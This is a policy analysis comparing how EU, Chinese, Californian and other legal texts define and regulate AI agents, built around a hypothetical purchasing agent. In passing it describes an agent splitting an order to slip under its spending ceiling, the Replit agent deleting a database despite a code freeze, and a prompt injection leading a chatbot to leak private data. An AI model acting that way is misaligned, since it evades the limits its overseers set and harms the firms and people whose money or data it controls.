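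Even where the duties apply, a stop button cannot undo what an agent has already done, such as sending 45 rejection letters. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that the Act still expects a system to stop in a safe state. They argue that real control depends on technical measures such as automated logging and detection of unusual behaviour, whereas the Act treats oversight mainly as a matter of human attention.

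### Whether the existing terms are enough

On scope, the Commission regards the AI Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model as "sufficient to cover AI agents", so the rules for both apply without any new category. Nannini and colleagues largely agree that the Act already addresses the risks of agents in principle. They advise developers to spend less time classifying the architecture and more time listing everything the agent can do, the systems and data it can reach, and the people it affects. For the purchasing agent, that list would include the payroll files.

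Gardhouse and Oueslati agree that the Act applies to agents in principle, but argue that it falls short in practice. They propose standards and guidance from the AI Office rather than a new definition. The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because one is mainly answering the scope test and the other the substance test. The evidence supports both answers.

The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary" and has invited bids for work on evaluating their safety and security. In early 2026, Nannini and colleagues found no guidance from the AI Office specifically on agents. The transparency guidelines and the draft on high-risk systems have since covered parts of the subject, but a firm still has to consult several documents to work out how the rules apply to agents.

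### China's definition and its levels of authority

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator), the state planning agency and the industry ministry jointly issued Implementation Opinions on intelligent agents. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), the Opinions define these agents as intelligent systems "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution".

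The purchasing agent has all five abilities. It reads emails and stock levels, stores notes on suppliers, chooses between offers, writes to salespeople and places orders. In the Chinese text, which Sinocism prints beside an English translation, the list has "and" before its last item, so a system presumably needs all five. This makes the definition narrower than Japan's. A spam filter would probably not qualify, since it hardly interacts with anyone. An agent that started each order with an empty memory would be borderline. The record it keeps during one order might count as memory, especially since the Opinions separately list "long-term memory" as a research subject.

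The definition does not require the agent to act on somebody's behalf. The Chinese word *dàilǐ* means an agent in that sense, but the Opinions use *zhìnéngtǐ*, or "intelligent entity", which emphasises autonomy, as DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025) explains. A later provision on who may decide what introduces the user and distinguishes three levels of authority. The wholesaler might apply them as follows.

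| Level in the Opinions | Possible use by the wholesaler |
|---|---|
| Decisions reserved for the user | Changing the firm's delivery address or a supplier's bank details |
| Decisions that need the user's authorisation | Ordering from a new supplier, or spending more than $1,000 |
| Decisions the agent makes itself | Reordering paper from the usual supplier |

The examples are hypothetical, because the Opinions do not assign any decision to a level. Under the Opinions, users should also keep the right to know about autonomous actions and the final say over them, and agents should not go beyond what the user authorised. This is a better starting point for the manager than the EU's list of high-risk uses, since it applies to an agent that buys paper as well as to one that ranks people. If the agent split a $9,000 order to get under its $5,000 ceiling, it would arguably have exceeded its authorisation,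 even though the ordering system accepted both halves. The final say is less useful once a supplier has received the order, and the EU's stop button has much the same problem.

The regulators' reasons for singling out agents also apply to the purchasing agent. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) attributes risks such as privacy leaks and unauthorised actions to agents' high autonomy and high permissions. Yet the definition covers only agents' abilities, not their permissions, so it may include an agent that can send one message a day as well as one that can empty a bank account.

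### Whether the Opinions bind firms

The Opinions do not appear to bind firms directly. Chinese ministries usually issue binding rules as "measures" or "provisions" that specify an effective date and penalties, and the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains neither. Xinhua's official English report calls the Opinions guidelines. Where the Opinions mention companies, they mostly "encourage" or "guide" them, for example to follow standards and write rules for their own industry. Much of the rest instructs government bodies to research, explore or develop something.

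The strictest provision directs the cyberspace authorities and other regulators to determine where firms may use agents in sensitive sectors and key industries, and to introduce measures such as registration, testing and product recalls. Geopolitechs expects agents in finance, healthcare and public services to face much heavier requirements. That is plausible, but the provision tells regulators to follow existing laws and standards, so a firm's duty would come from those laws or from a later rule. For lower-risk uses such as office work, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting, rules set by platforms and industry self-regulation.

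The Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services take effect on 15 July 2026, a date some commentators wrongly give for when the Opinions become enforceable. The confusion may have arisen because articles such as IAPP's *China's new AI rules* discuss the two texts together. The Cyberspace Administration and four other departments released the Measures on 10 April with the July effective date, as Jiang reported in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (2026). The Measures cover public services that simulate human personality and provide sustained emotional interaction, such as AI companions, and make providers liable for violations, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. They do not cover an agent that negotiates the price of printer paper, even if it writes in a friendly tone.

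Firms still have reasons to follow the Opinions. The Cyberspace Administration also enforces binding rules on AI, so a company that depends on its goodwill may choose to follow its voluntary advice. DigiChina points out that agents can also fall under existing Chinese law on generative AI or recommendation algorithms. The Opinions also support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, which could make some of their aims binding.

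### The purchasing agent under both texts

Suppose the wholesaler has one branch in Rotterdam and another in Shanghai, with the same agent in each.

| | EU AI Act | China's Implementation Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text cover the agent? | Yes, as an AI system | Yes, as an agent |
| Does it bind companies? | Yes | Not by itself |
| What does it expect when the agent buys paper? | People who deal with the agent should know that it is AI | The user should decide which purchases need authorisation |
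| Does it require a spending limit? | No | No, though agents should stay within their authorisation |
| What if the agent ranks job applicants? | High-risk duties from December 2027 | Stricter measures if regulators treat recruitment as sensitive |

The Rotterdam manager could comply with the Act and never consider what the agent may spend. The Shanghai manager who read the Opinions would have to think about authority, but could ignore the Opinions without breaking any rule in them. Neither text requires the ordering system to reject an order above $5,000. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think fears of uncontrollable agents are overstated because people can impose hard limits, such as credit ceilings and access permissions. That argument depends on the limits firms set, and the Opinions leave most of those limits to the firms.

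Although China's Opinions define agents separately from other AI, they classify them by where people use them and how much harm they could do, which is close to what the EU does without a definition. The definition's main effect so far is to bring permissions, agent identity, behavioural controls and communication between agents together in one document. A Chinese standards body can now write rules for "agents" using an official definition, while European bodies have to cover the same subjects in standards for AI systems in general.

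The exact wording will matter more if those standards become mandatory. A developer might then remove a purchasing agent's memory between orders and argue that the product is no longer an agent, although it could still spend just as much.

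## California's attempt to define agentic AI in statute

China's regulators put their definition of agents in a policy document that does not itself bind companies. In June 2026 Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, tried to put a definition into law. His Senate Bill 1106 would have been the first US law, state or federal, to define agentic AI, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit that commented on the bill. It failed in August, after Cabaldon, CAIDP and the staff of a legislative committee each proposed different wording. The bill was modest, but the proposed definitions would have covered quite different sets of systems.

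### What the bill would have required

Cabaldon wanted to give lawmakers and state departments a term they could build on. He argued that AI systems differ in their authority, capabilities and risks, and that a legislature without terms to distinguish them might regulate some too heavily and others too lightly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106 (Cabaldon)* (2026), the staff analysis for a hearing on 1 July, sets out this reasoning and the bill's two new duties.

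Both duties fell on state bodies. California's Office of Emergency Services already analyses how generative AI could threaten critical infrastructure, and it would also have had to consider agentic AI in its recommendations. The Department of Technology already compiles an annual inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, such as software that helps decide who gets housing or credit. The committee added agentic AI to this inventory, apparently regardless of its level of risk. If a state agency used the same purchasing agent as the wholesaler, the department would have had to record what the agent could decide, the alternatives, any research findings on its benefits, and the safeguards in place.

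The committee's draft extended most of the inventory's items to agents, but not the one on the categories of data a system uses. The entry for the purchasing agent could therefore have been complete without mentioning that the agent could open the payroll files. The duty to report also expires at the start of 2029, so the legislature would probably have received only one or two reports covering agents.

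The bill imposed no new duties on companies. Cabaldon added the definition to a law that makes developers disclose the data they use to train generative AI, but did not change the law's requirements.

### A 39–0 vote on a different subject

The Senate passed SB 1106 by a vote of 39–0 when the bill dealt with data brokers, companies that sell personal information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. That version would have given brokers 30 days instead of 45 to act on deletion requests, as the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1106 (Cabaldon)* (2026) explains. The bill was changed to address agentic AI only after the vote, but the committee's analysis lists the vote just above that new subject, so a reader could easily conclude that the whole Senate had approved a definition of agentic AI.

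| Date in 2026 | Event | Subject of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February | Cabaldon introduces the bill | Data brokers |
| 6 April | Senate privacy committee approves it, 8–0 | Data brokers |
| 20 April | Senate appropriations committee approves it, 5–0 | Data brokers |
| 19 May | Senate passes it, 39–0 | Data brokers |
| 11 June | Cabaldon replaces the text in the Assembly | Agentic AI |
| 1 July | Assembly privacy committee approves it with a new definition, 12–0 | Agentic AI |
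| 13 August | Assembly appropriations committee holds it | Agentic AI |

Two websites that track legislation confirm this order. FastDemocracy's *Data brokers* (2026) shows no amendment between the bill's introduction and the Senate vote, and the July text on GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026) lists amendments only in the Assembly. GovBuddy's summary was out of date in mid-August, when it still described the data-broker bill. Replacing a bill's contents in the second chamber is common in California, where it is called "gut and amend", and it saves the author from starting again. The Senate would still have had to approve the new text before it could become law.

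The only recorded vote on agents took place on 1 July, when three of the 15 committee members did not vote, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2026). That vote also replaced the June definition, so no legislator ever voted to keep the June wording.

The bill then went onto the suspense file, where the Assembly Appropriations Committee collects bills that would cost the state money and decides on them together. It was number 73 of 293 on the committee's *Agenda* (2026) for 13 August. The committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) lists the result as "Hold in committee" and gives no reason. Cost is a plausible explanation, since a larger inventory takes staff time. The committee's other decisions that day don't suggest that it opposed AI bills in general. It held a bill on human oversight of AI in critical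 infrastructure but advanced SB 813, on AI safety standards, which later appeared in the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. SB 1106 lapsed with the session, so Cabaldon would need a new bill to try again.

Cabaldon got further with SB 1159, which mentions agents without defining them. The bill responded to incidents such as the submission of more than 20,000 apparently AI-generated comments to an air-quality regulator in Southern California. Under the June version, AI systems, "autonomous agents" and robots would not count as persons entitled to request public records or comment at public meetings, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026). The bill's definition of AI already covers agents, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether a system is an agent. Both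 chambers passed the bill, and it reached the governor on 28 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026).

### The June definition

The June text of SB 1106 defined agentic AI as "stochastic" AI that could meet three conditions, alone or together with other agentic AI.

| Condition | In plain terms | Does the purchasing agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Multistep or abstract objectives | It splits a goal into tasks or delegates them, and revises the tasks as it goes | Yes, it checks stock, compares quotations and then orders |
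| Executing actions | It carries out actions, for example by using outside tools, buying things or signing in to accounts | Yes, it places orders |
| Reaching outside its own system | It leaves the network or shell of the AI system or of its user | Probably, since its orders and emails go to suppliers |

The text also excluded any system that could respond only to direct instructions and had neither a way out of its network nor access to a shell, a program through which a user or an agent runs commands on a computer. This exclusion added little, because a system with no way out of its network would already have failed the condition on reaching outside.

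The word "stochastic" caused more trouble. A language model calculates how probable each possible next word is and usually picks one partly at random, which makes it stochastic. Developers can often turn the randomness off so that the model always picks the most probable word. The purchasing agent would still buy paper under the same $5,000 limit, but its developer could argue that it was no longer stochastic AI and therefore not agentic. The argument might fail, since small differences in how computers carry out the calculation can still change the output, but a court would need to hear from engineers to decide whether the law applied.

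### CAIDP's objections and its alternative

CAIDP supported the bill on condition that the definition changed. It objected to "stochastic" because the word describes today's large language models but not every agent. Companies are also exploring designs that combine these models with older kinds of autonomous system, and regulators would have to establish how stochastic each one was. The objection is convincing because randomness has little to do with why people worry about agents, and a predictable agent with access to a bank account could also empty it.

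CAIDP also objected that a system had to meet all three conditions. An agent that carried out tasks by itself and used outside services would fall outside the definition if it could not also leave its network unaided. CAIDP argued that developers and other experts describe agents as having one or more marks of agency to varying degrees. The objection is right about the network condition but less persuasive as a general argument against cumulative conditions, since a definition that any one mark could satisfy would cover a lot of ordinary software.

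The remaining criticism, that details such as leaving a network, making purchases and signing in to accounts were either too narrow or likely to become outdated, is only partly fair. Purchases and accounts were alternatives in a list that also included "controlling or executing actions or tasks", which covers almost anything an agent might do, so they made the condition longer but not narrower. The criticism is fairer for leaving the network, which was a requirement on its own.

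CAIDP, which had criticised the June definition for missing dangerous systems, proposed an alternative that dropped "stochastic" in favour of California's existing definition of AI. It also replaced "all" with "or", so a system could qualify by working towards a defined goal with little or no human intervention, by breaking up multistep objectives, or by carrying out actions with external tools on a user's behalf. However, the system also had to consist of "multiple coordinated AI agents", which excluded any agent working alone. CAIDP's wording would therefore have left out the wholesaler's single purchasing agent, which the June text probably included.

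### Where the plural came from

CAIDP's phrase matches the OECD's use of "agentic AI". On 13 February 2026 the OECD published *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a working paper prepared by Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto of its AI division, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. The paper collects existing definitions of AI agents and agentic AI, identifies their most common features, and matches these to the parts of the OECD's definition of an AI system. The Assembly committee's staff drew on the paper when they looked for better wording.

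The OECD paper treats an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts on it with some autonomy. The agent uses tools when needed to reach specific goals, and adapts as its inputs and context change. Agentic AI generally means several such agents that coordinate, divide tasks and pursue complex objectives over long periods, in less predictable settings and with minimal supervision. An OECD article about the paper, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, calls the two "closely related, but not interchangeable".

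The purchasing agent is an AI agent in this sense but not agentic AI. If the wholesaler added one agent to forecast demand and another to arrange deliveries, and the three divided the work among themselves for months, together they would be agentic AI. Cabaldon's statement to the committee described agentic AI systems as "also known as AI agents", but the OECD rejects treating the two terms as synonyms.

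The OECD's distinction helps describe systems, but it would be a poor trigger for a legal duty. One agent with access to a bank account can do more damage than three that sort the post. A developer could also merge three cooperating agents into one and sell much the same product outside the definition. Aranda and Sugimoto were examining how people use the words, though, and the features that definitions mention most often are not necessarily the ones a law should use. The OECD article suggests that later work should sort systems by their autonomy, adaptiveness, field of use and scale of impact, which would be more useful to a legislator than counting agents.

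The OECD article also stresses that agentic AI is "socio-technical", meaning that one has to understand it together with the people, institutions and other agents it interacts with. This is sensible, but it does not help a developer decide, before selling a product, whether a statute applies to it.

### Simple and broad

The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection judged definitions of umbrella terms such as "agentic AI" by whether they were simple and broad. They considered a definition simple if businesses, consumers, agencies and courts could use it to tell whether a law covered a product without resolving technical questions about its design. They considered it broad if it could be used in many different laws and would still fit when developers changed how they built their systems. They thought a durable definition describes what a system does rather than how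 it does it.

They pointed to California's definition of AI, which the state adapted mainly from the OECD's. It took effect on 1 January 2025, and 18 months later it appeared in 13 sections of the state's codes. If a definition used in many laws turns out to be too narrow, legislators may have to amend all of them, whereas if it is too broad, the drafters of each new law can limit its duties to a smaller group, such as a "covered AI system".

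The staff concluded that the June text was "neither simple nor broad". As an example of a possibly better definition, they described agentic AI as an AI system made up of one or more agents that can, wholly or partly by themselves, break down tasks, adapt to changing conditions, and choose, direct or carry out actions towards complex objectives. This definition kept the OECD's ideas about dividing up tasks but, by saying "one or more", dropped its requirement of several agents, so it clearly covers the purchasing agent.

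The illustration is shorter than the June text and contains no engineering terms, but it defines agentic AI by reference to "agents" without defining that word. It also requires "complex objectives", and the wholesaler's lawyer could argue that keeping 200 boxes of paper in stock is not complex. A court would probably reject that argument because the agent compares offers and negotiates, but the staff's own test was that people should be able to tell whether the definition applies without going to court.

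A broad definition is also safe only if someone narrows it, but SB 1106 applied its inventory requirement directly to the umbrella term. The Department of Technology would therefore have had to list every system that the definition covered by mistake.

### Six hard cases

Whether a definition is over-inclusive or under-inclusive depends on which systems it should cover. In the table below, a system counts as an agent if an AI model chooses its own series of actions and can change something beyond the answer it gives its user.

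The thermostat switches the heating on below 20°C. An employee starts the office macro, which copies stock figures into an order form the same way each time. The trading algorithm uses a trained model with no randomness to split large share orders and decide when to place each part. The chatbot can plan several searches to answer a question but cannot do anything else. The coding agent edits files and runs programs on a computer with no network connection, and its model runs on the same computer.

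| System | Should it count? | June text | Committee's illustrative text | OECD's description of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Out | Out | In, if read literally: over-inclusive |
| Scripted office macro | No | Out | Out | Out |
| Trading algorithm | Yes | Out: under-inclusive | Probably in | In |
| Chatbot with web search | No | Probably in: over-inclusive | Probably in: over-inclusive | Probably in: over-inclusive |
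| Coding agent confined to one machine | Yes | Out: under-inclusive | In | In |
| Purchasing agent | Yes | In | In | In |

The most debatable judgment is the "no" for the chatbot. The chatbot only reads web pages, but a prompt injection in one of them could make it put private information into its next search request. Someone worried mainly about leaks would want the chatbot covered, and would then consider all three texts correct.

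The coding agent shows the problem with the June text's condition on reaching outside. If a programmer asks the agent to tidy up an app that stores customer records, it splits the job into tasks, changes some files, runs the app, reads the error messages and tries again, which meets the condition on multistep objectives. It also runs commands and can delete files, so it meets the condition on executing actions. But it cannot leave the computer's network, because the computer has no network. Its developer's opponents might argue that it leaves its shell whenever it starts another program, but running a command through a shell is not leaving it in the ordinary sense of the word.

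The agent therefore falls outside the June definition, although it could delete the only copy of the customer records. The exclusion for systems without network or shell access does not apply, since the agent has a shell, but a system must still meet the definition itself. Isolating an agent protects strangers but not the data on the machine, which weakens a possible defense of this result, that isolation is good practice and deserves some reward.

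Developers could also exploit the condition. Osmond and Jego warn that badly drawn rules on agentic AI create safe harbours for the design choices that determine whether a system causes harm. A developer could run the purchasing agent on an isolated machine, where it writes orders to a file, and use an ordinary script to send the file to suppliers every hour and bring back their replies. The agent would never leave its network, but it would still buy the wholesaler's paper, with much the same risk of ordering 10,000 boxes.

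Read word for word, the OECD's description has the opposite problem, because it makes the thermostat an AI agent. A thermostat perceives its environment by measuring the temperature and acts on it by switching on the heating. It has a degree of autonomy, since nobody approves each switch. It also has a specific goal and responds when its input changes. The description mentions tools only "as needed", and a thermostat doesn't need any.

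Aranda and Sugimoto could fairly reply that their paper builds on the OECD's definition of an AI system, which requires inference, and that a thermostat with one fixed rule doesn't infer. A legislature that adopted both texts would exclude that thermostat. But a learning thermostat infers from past use when people will arrive at the office, so it would still count as an agent. This hardly matters in a research paper, but if California had used the paper's description for its inventory, the Department of Technology would have had to list the learning thermostats in state offices alongside agents that spend public money.

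### The wording that the committee adopted

The committee accepted a new definition from Cabaldon instead of its staff's illustration, and the new definition entered the bill on 2 July. It defined agentic AI as an AI system that could pursue multistep or abstract goals by splitting them up or delegating them, adjust its behaviour according to results, and "act in the world". Its examples of acting were executing code, using outside tools and making purchases. It dropped the word "stochastic" and no longer required a system to leave its network.

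The July text addressed CAIDP's main criticisms without limiting the term to groups of agents. It gives the same results as the staff's illustration on the six cases, so it includes the coding agent and the trading algorithm. It probably still includes the chatbot, because a web search is an outside tool.

The drafting was hurried, however. The list of examples ends with "or operating outside its own", which is missing a noun, perhaps "network" or "environment". GovBuddy's copy of the July bill has the same unfinished phrase in two sections, so nobody had corrected it when the committee's amendments went into the text. The mistake would probably have done little harm, since the phrase was only one of several examples, but other laws might have copied it.

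A more serious problem is that the definition may exclude agents that need human approval. Under the July text, the system adjusts its behaviour "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent". If a manager approves only the larger orders, the purchasing agent still adjusts its plans between approvals and remains within the definition. If somebody must approve every action, it arguably does not, unless "can" in the definition refers to what the product could do with that setting switched off. A state agency could therefore have argued that its purchasing agent did not belong in the inventory because an employee approved all 1,000 of its daily actions, even if that employee had stopped reading them. Japan's guidelines avoid the question by including systems with only a certain degree of autonomy.

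## Arguments for and against a legal definition

SB 1106 failed, but no one had argued publicly that agents should stay undefined, so another legislature may well try to define them. Supporters of a definition can argue that agents need some duties that other AI does not, and that a duty needs a trigger, a condition people can check to see whether the duty applies to them. Existing legal terms do not single out agents, so on this argument the law should define them. Each step is plausible, but someone who accepts them all could still choose a trigger other than the word "agent".

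### Duties that only agents would need

Gardhouse and colleagues make the general case for separate duties for agents. They argue that rules for conventional AI assume a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and its output reaches the world through a person, and that neither assumption holds for agents.

Other writers propose specific duties. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that websites should ordinarily admit agents that a user has authorised, and that these agents should disclose whom they act for and why. Such duties make little sense for a chatbot that only answers its user. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) propose a "traffic light" system that authorises tasks in stages according to their risk, and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. Under these rules, the wholesaler's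 agent might be allowed to reorder paper freely, required to get approval for a new supplier, and barred from guaranteeing another firm's debts.

These duties depend less on a legal definition of an agent than they seem to, because they also make sense for simpler software. A script that buys concert tickets acts for somebody too, and the ticket seller has the same reason to ask who that is as it would with an agent. If nobody may delegate a guarantee to software, a court does not have to decide whether the software was an agent.

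Desai (2026) doubts that the law should be the first resort. He argues that modern software engineering already deals with several concerns about agents, in ways arguably stronger than the law's discipline of human agents. His main example is client-server architecture, in which one program sends a request and another accepts or rejects it. The wholesaler's ordering system works this way when it rejects an order above $5,000. Desai explains well how to control an agent, but somebody still has to configure the server. Replit's database was also a server, and it carried out the deletion because the agent's account had permission. A legal duty could give firms a reason to use the engineering Desai recommends.

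### Whether a duty needs a precise trigger

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) sets out six requirements for a legal definition. It should not cover too much or too little, and it should be precise, understandable, easy to apply and flexible enough to accommodate technical change. Some of these are also legal requirements. Under US constitutional law, for example, a court can strike down a statute so vague that people of ordinary intelligence have to guess what it means.

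Negligence law does not need a definition of an agent, because it requires reasonable care whatever software is involved. But courts mostly apply it after harm has occurred, when they can look back at what happened. A firm needs to know beforehand whether it must keep a log or register a system. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, for example, calls for standardised agent IDs, and a firm cannot assign them without knowing which of its programs need one. The case for a precise legal definition is therefore strong for duties that apply in advance, but weak for liability.

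Existing legal terms rarely single out agents. The definitions of AI in California and the EU cover the purchasing agent along with chatbots and credit-scoring software. EU data protection law has rules on automated decisions that significantly affect a person. These rules can cover a credit refusal by software with no tools, but would not normally cover an agent's order for paper. The lack of a separate term for agents is a gap only if some duty should apply to agents alone, and the examples above do not establish that.

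### One term for many statutes

A shared term could also prevent conflicting definitions. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) counted 210 bills in 42 US states in 2025 that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. It found that differences between definitions already affect which products a law covers. Maine, for example, defines a chatbot as any software that simulates human conversation. New York's definition of an AI companion is narrower and refers to features such as remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about emotions. A company that sells the same customer-service bot in both states has to check it against both definitions, and a company that sells agents might eventually have to check them against 50.

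However, the two states were regulating different things. Maine's definition suits a law against deceiving people about whether they are talking to a machine, while New York was regulating software that keeps people company. A single definition would probably have served one of these purposes badly. Agents raise at least as many separate questions, including who is bound by a contract, who pays when an agent deletes a database and what a job applicant should know.

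A shared term also spreads its mistakes, such as the unfinished phrase in SB 1106, to every statute that copies it.

### Regulating acts instead of technologies

Opponents of a definition can argue that the law should deal with what happens, whatever technology is involved. Schuett quotes Casey and Lemley, who see no need for rules on whether a partly self-driving car is a robot, since the law can regulate unsafe driving instead.

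Nannini and colleagues show how far this approach can go under existing EU law. They sort agents into nine common types and list the laws that each type's actions can trigger. An agent that writes code, for example, may trigger product security rules if the code goes into a connected device. The agents mostly share the same basic design, but their legal position depends on the field they work in, the actions they take and the people they affect.

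US law on liability supports the same conclusion. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that a California statute bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford white paper arguing that autonomy alone should not create a gap in responsibility. The wholesaler could not escape a claim by blaming its AI agent, even though no statute defines the term.

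The weakness of this approach is that people can complain only about harms they notice. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer that uses hidden instructions to make a shopping agent favour retailers who share their revenue. Suppose the wholesaler buys $2 million of stock a year and its agent's hidden preferences raise prices by 3%. The firm would lose $60,000 a year, and the manager would have no reason to suspect anything. A duty to disclose such arrangements would help, but it would have to apply before anyone could prove harm. The duty need not be limited to agents, because a price-comparison website can hide the same kind of deal.

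### Degrees of agency, dated features and avoidance

Another objection is that agency comes in degrees, so any legal threshold is arbitrary. In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus definition of an agent and instead described four characteristics that systems can have to varying degrees.

The law often draws lines through gradual differences, as with speed limits and voting ages. Driving automation has six standard levels, which US and EU policymakers have adopted. The European think tank interface points out that British law shifts responsibility from the driver to the manufacturer or software developer as a vehicle becomes more autonomous, and it proposes levels of autonomy for AI agents by analogy.

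The analogy with levels of driving automation is useful but incomplete. Those levels mostly measure how much of the driving the person still has to do. An agent's risk also depends on what it can access, which Singapore's framework treats separately from autonomy. A scale of autonomy alone misses this part of the risk, which is a bigger problem than the arbitrary lines between its levels.

Technical features also go out of date, as CAIDP argued about the word "stochastic" in SB 1106. This is a good reason to leave engineering terms out of a legal definition, but not a reason to have no definition. Schuett thinks definitions based on what a system can do should still work well as technology advances, whereas it is uncertain whether developers will keep using today's techniques.

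Attempts to avoid the definition are harder to deal with. A company can call its agent an assistant or a workflow tool, but a court can ignore the label if the definition describes functions. Redesigning the product is more effective. Depending on the wording, a developer might escape the definition by switching off the model's randomness, clearing its memory between orders or merging three agents into one, and the product would be about as dangerous as before. A good definition would therefore depend on features that developers can remove only by reducing the risk, such as the power to make payments.

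### A definition with no duties attached

SB 1106 would have imposed no new duties on companies, so opponents can say that such a definition changes little. Supporters can reply that it gives officials a common vocabulary and lets them count the systems they use before they regulate anyone else's. That has some value if the count is meaningful. If the definition accidentally covered learning thermostats, a state with 10,000 thermostats and 50 agents would have an inventory that was more than 99% thermostats.

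If a legal definition imposes no duties, people have little reason to challenge its wording, so courts do not interpret it and its flaws can go unnoticed until a later statute attaches penalties to the term. By then, several other laws may depend on the definition.

### Osmond and Jego's survey

Osmond and Jego think the definitions themselves are the main problem. In March 2026 they compared eleven texts with the documentation of six companies that develop agents, and found four recurring kinds of error.

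| Error | Example they give | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Describing software as if it had a human mind | New South Wales: agents "perceive, plan, reason, decide" | A fair warning, though everyday words help non-experts apply a definition |
| Requiring several agents | The European Data Protection Supervisor and a European Commission report | Correct, because one agent with tools can do serious damage |
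| Treating autonomy as a matter of degree | The EU AI Act and NIST: "varying levels of autonomy" | Half right, because the loop is a change in design but people can supervise it more or less closely |
| Confusing stored text with learning | New South Wales and the Bank of Singapore | Right about the engineering, doubtful about the law |

Osmond and Jego explain that the model inside an agent normally stays fixed, and that its "memory" is text which the software adds to the prompt. They infer that a duty to reassess an agent because it has "learned" would respond to a change that never happened. But a new note in that memory can change how a recruitment agent ranks people, and the effect on applicants is the same whether the change is in the model or in a text file.

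The eleven texts in the survey are also more varied than the abstract's term "regulatory instruments" suggests. One is a press release from the Bank of Singapore, and another is an academic working paper on AI systems that obey treaties. Osmond and Jego blame the errors largely on drafting without meaningful help from computer scientists, but they do not examine who drafted each text. Their explanation is hard to believe for NIST, which is a technical agency.

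Osmond and Jego's treatment of Singapore is out of date. They criticise the country's 2020 framework for its account of AI systems with "full control", but IMDA had published its framework for agents two months before their paper. In the newer framework, IMDA prefers limits enforced by software, which is close to what Osmond and Jego ask regulators to do. Including it would have weakened their claim that no framework describes agents adequately.

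Osmond and Jego make a more serious mistake when they write that an agentic system is "strictly bound" by its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the tools it can use. They are right about tools but wrong about prompts, as the Replit deletion showed. The code freeze in that case came from the user rather than the system prompt, but both are text that a model may fail to follow. Osmond and Jego seem to recognise this elsewhere, when they criticise the paper on treaties for relying on a model to police itself, which they call advanced prompt engineering rather than a structural constraint.

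Their own definition has several of the faults they find in others. They define agentic AI as an autonomous system that pursues defined goals by perceiving its context, planning and carrying out multi-step actions. "Perceiving" and "planning" are among the words they object to in the New South Wales guidance. The definition also requires that the system need only "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree. It says the system acts through "tools, external systems, and other agents", so a literal reader could conclude that an agent working alone does not qualify.

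The final words are the worst for legal purposes, because a statute should also cover systems that fail, and these words require the system to be "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails". Replit's agent was not doing so when it deleted the database. A developer could therefore argue that its agent stopped being agentic AI when it did the damage. Schuett describes a similar fault in definitions that require AI to achieve its goals, which would exclude a self-driving car that cannot recognise pedestrians.

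Osmond and Jego are more convincing about what regulators should examine. They argue that access controls and tool permissions determine what an agent can do, and that developers' choices about these can be audited. This is a good argument for regulating permissions, and it does not depend on finding the right definition of agentic AI.

### The "electronic agent" of 1999

US law defined a kind of agent long before language models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reports that 49 of the 50 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses independently to start an action or respond to electronic records, "without review or action by an individual".

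The definition exists mainly to establish that a contract can arise even when no person looked at the deal. Under the version of the Act on the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* page, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. According to the drafters' official comment, the necessary intention comes from the way people program and use the machine. Hoffman, a law professor, describes this as a rule of attribution, under which the legal effect of the agent's acts falls on the deployer regardless of whether software can intend anything.

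For the wholesaler, this means an order for 10,000 boxes can be a valid contract even though the manager never saw it. Hoffman slightly overstates the point, however, because the Act provides that a contract "may" be formed and leaves the terms and most questions about mistakes to other law.

The definition would be far too broad as a description of AI agents, because it covers a fixed script that reorders paper and the checkout page of an online shop as well as the wholesaler's purchasing agent. The breadth does no harm, because all three raise the same question about contracts and the same answer suits them. The breadth also helped the definition last. In 1999 the drafters had preset programs in mind, but they foresaw software that could learn from experience and expected courts to interpret the term accordingly.

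The Act also includes a modest safeguard against mistakes. Suppose a sole trader selling to the wholesaler's agent types a price of $3 a box instead of $30. If the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, the trader can cancel the deal by reporting the mistake promptly, returning any payment and taking no benefit from the deal. The wholesaler cannot remove this right by contract, but it can avoid such cancellations by having its agent ask the trader to confirm the price. The rule therefore encourages safer design without requiring a particular one.

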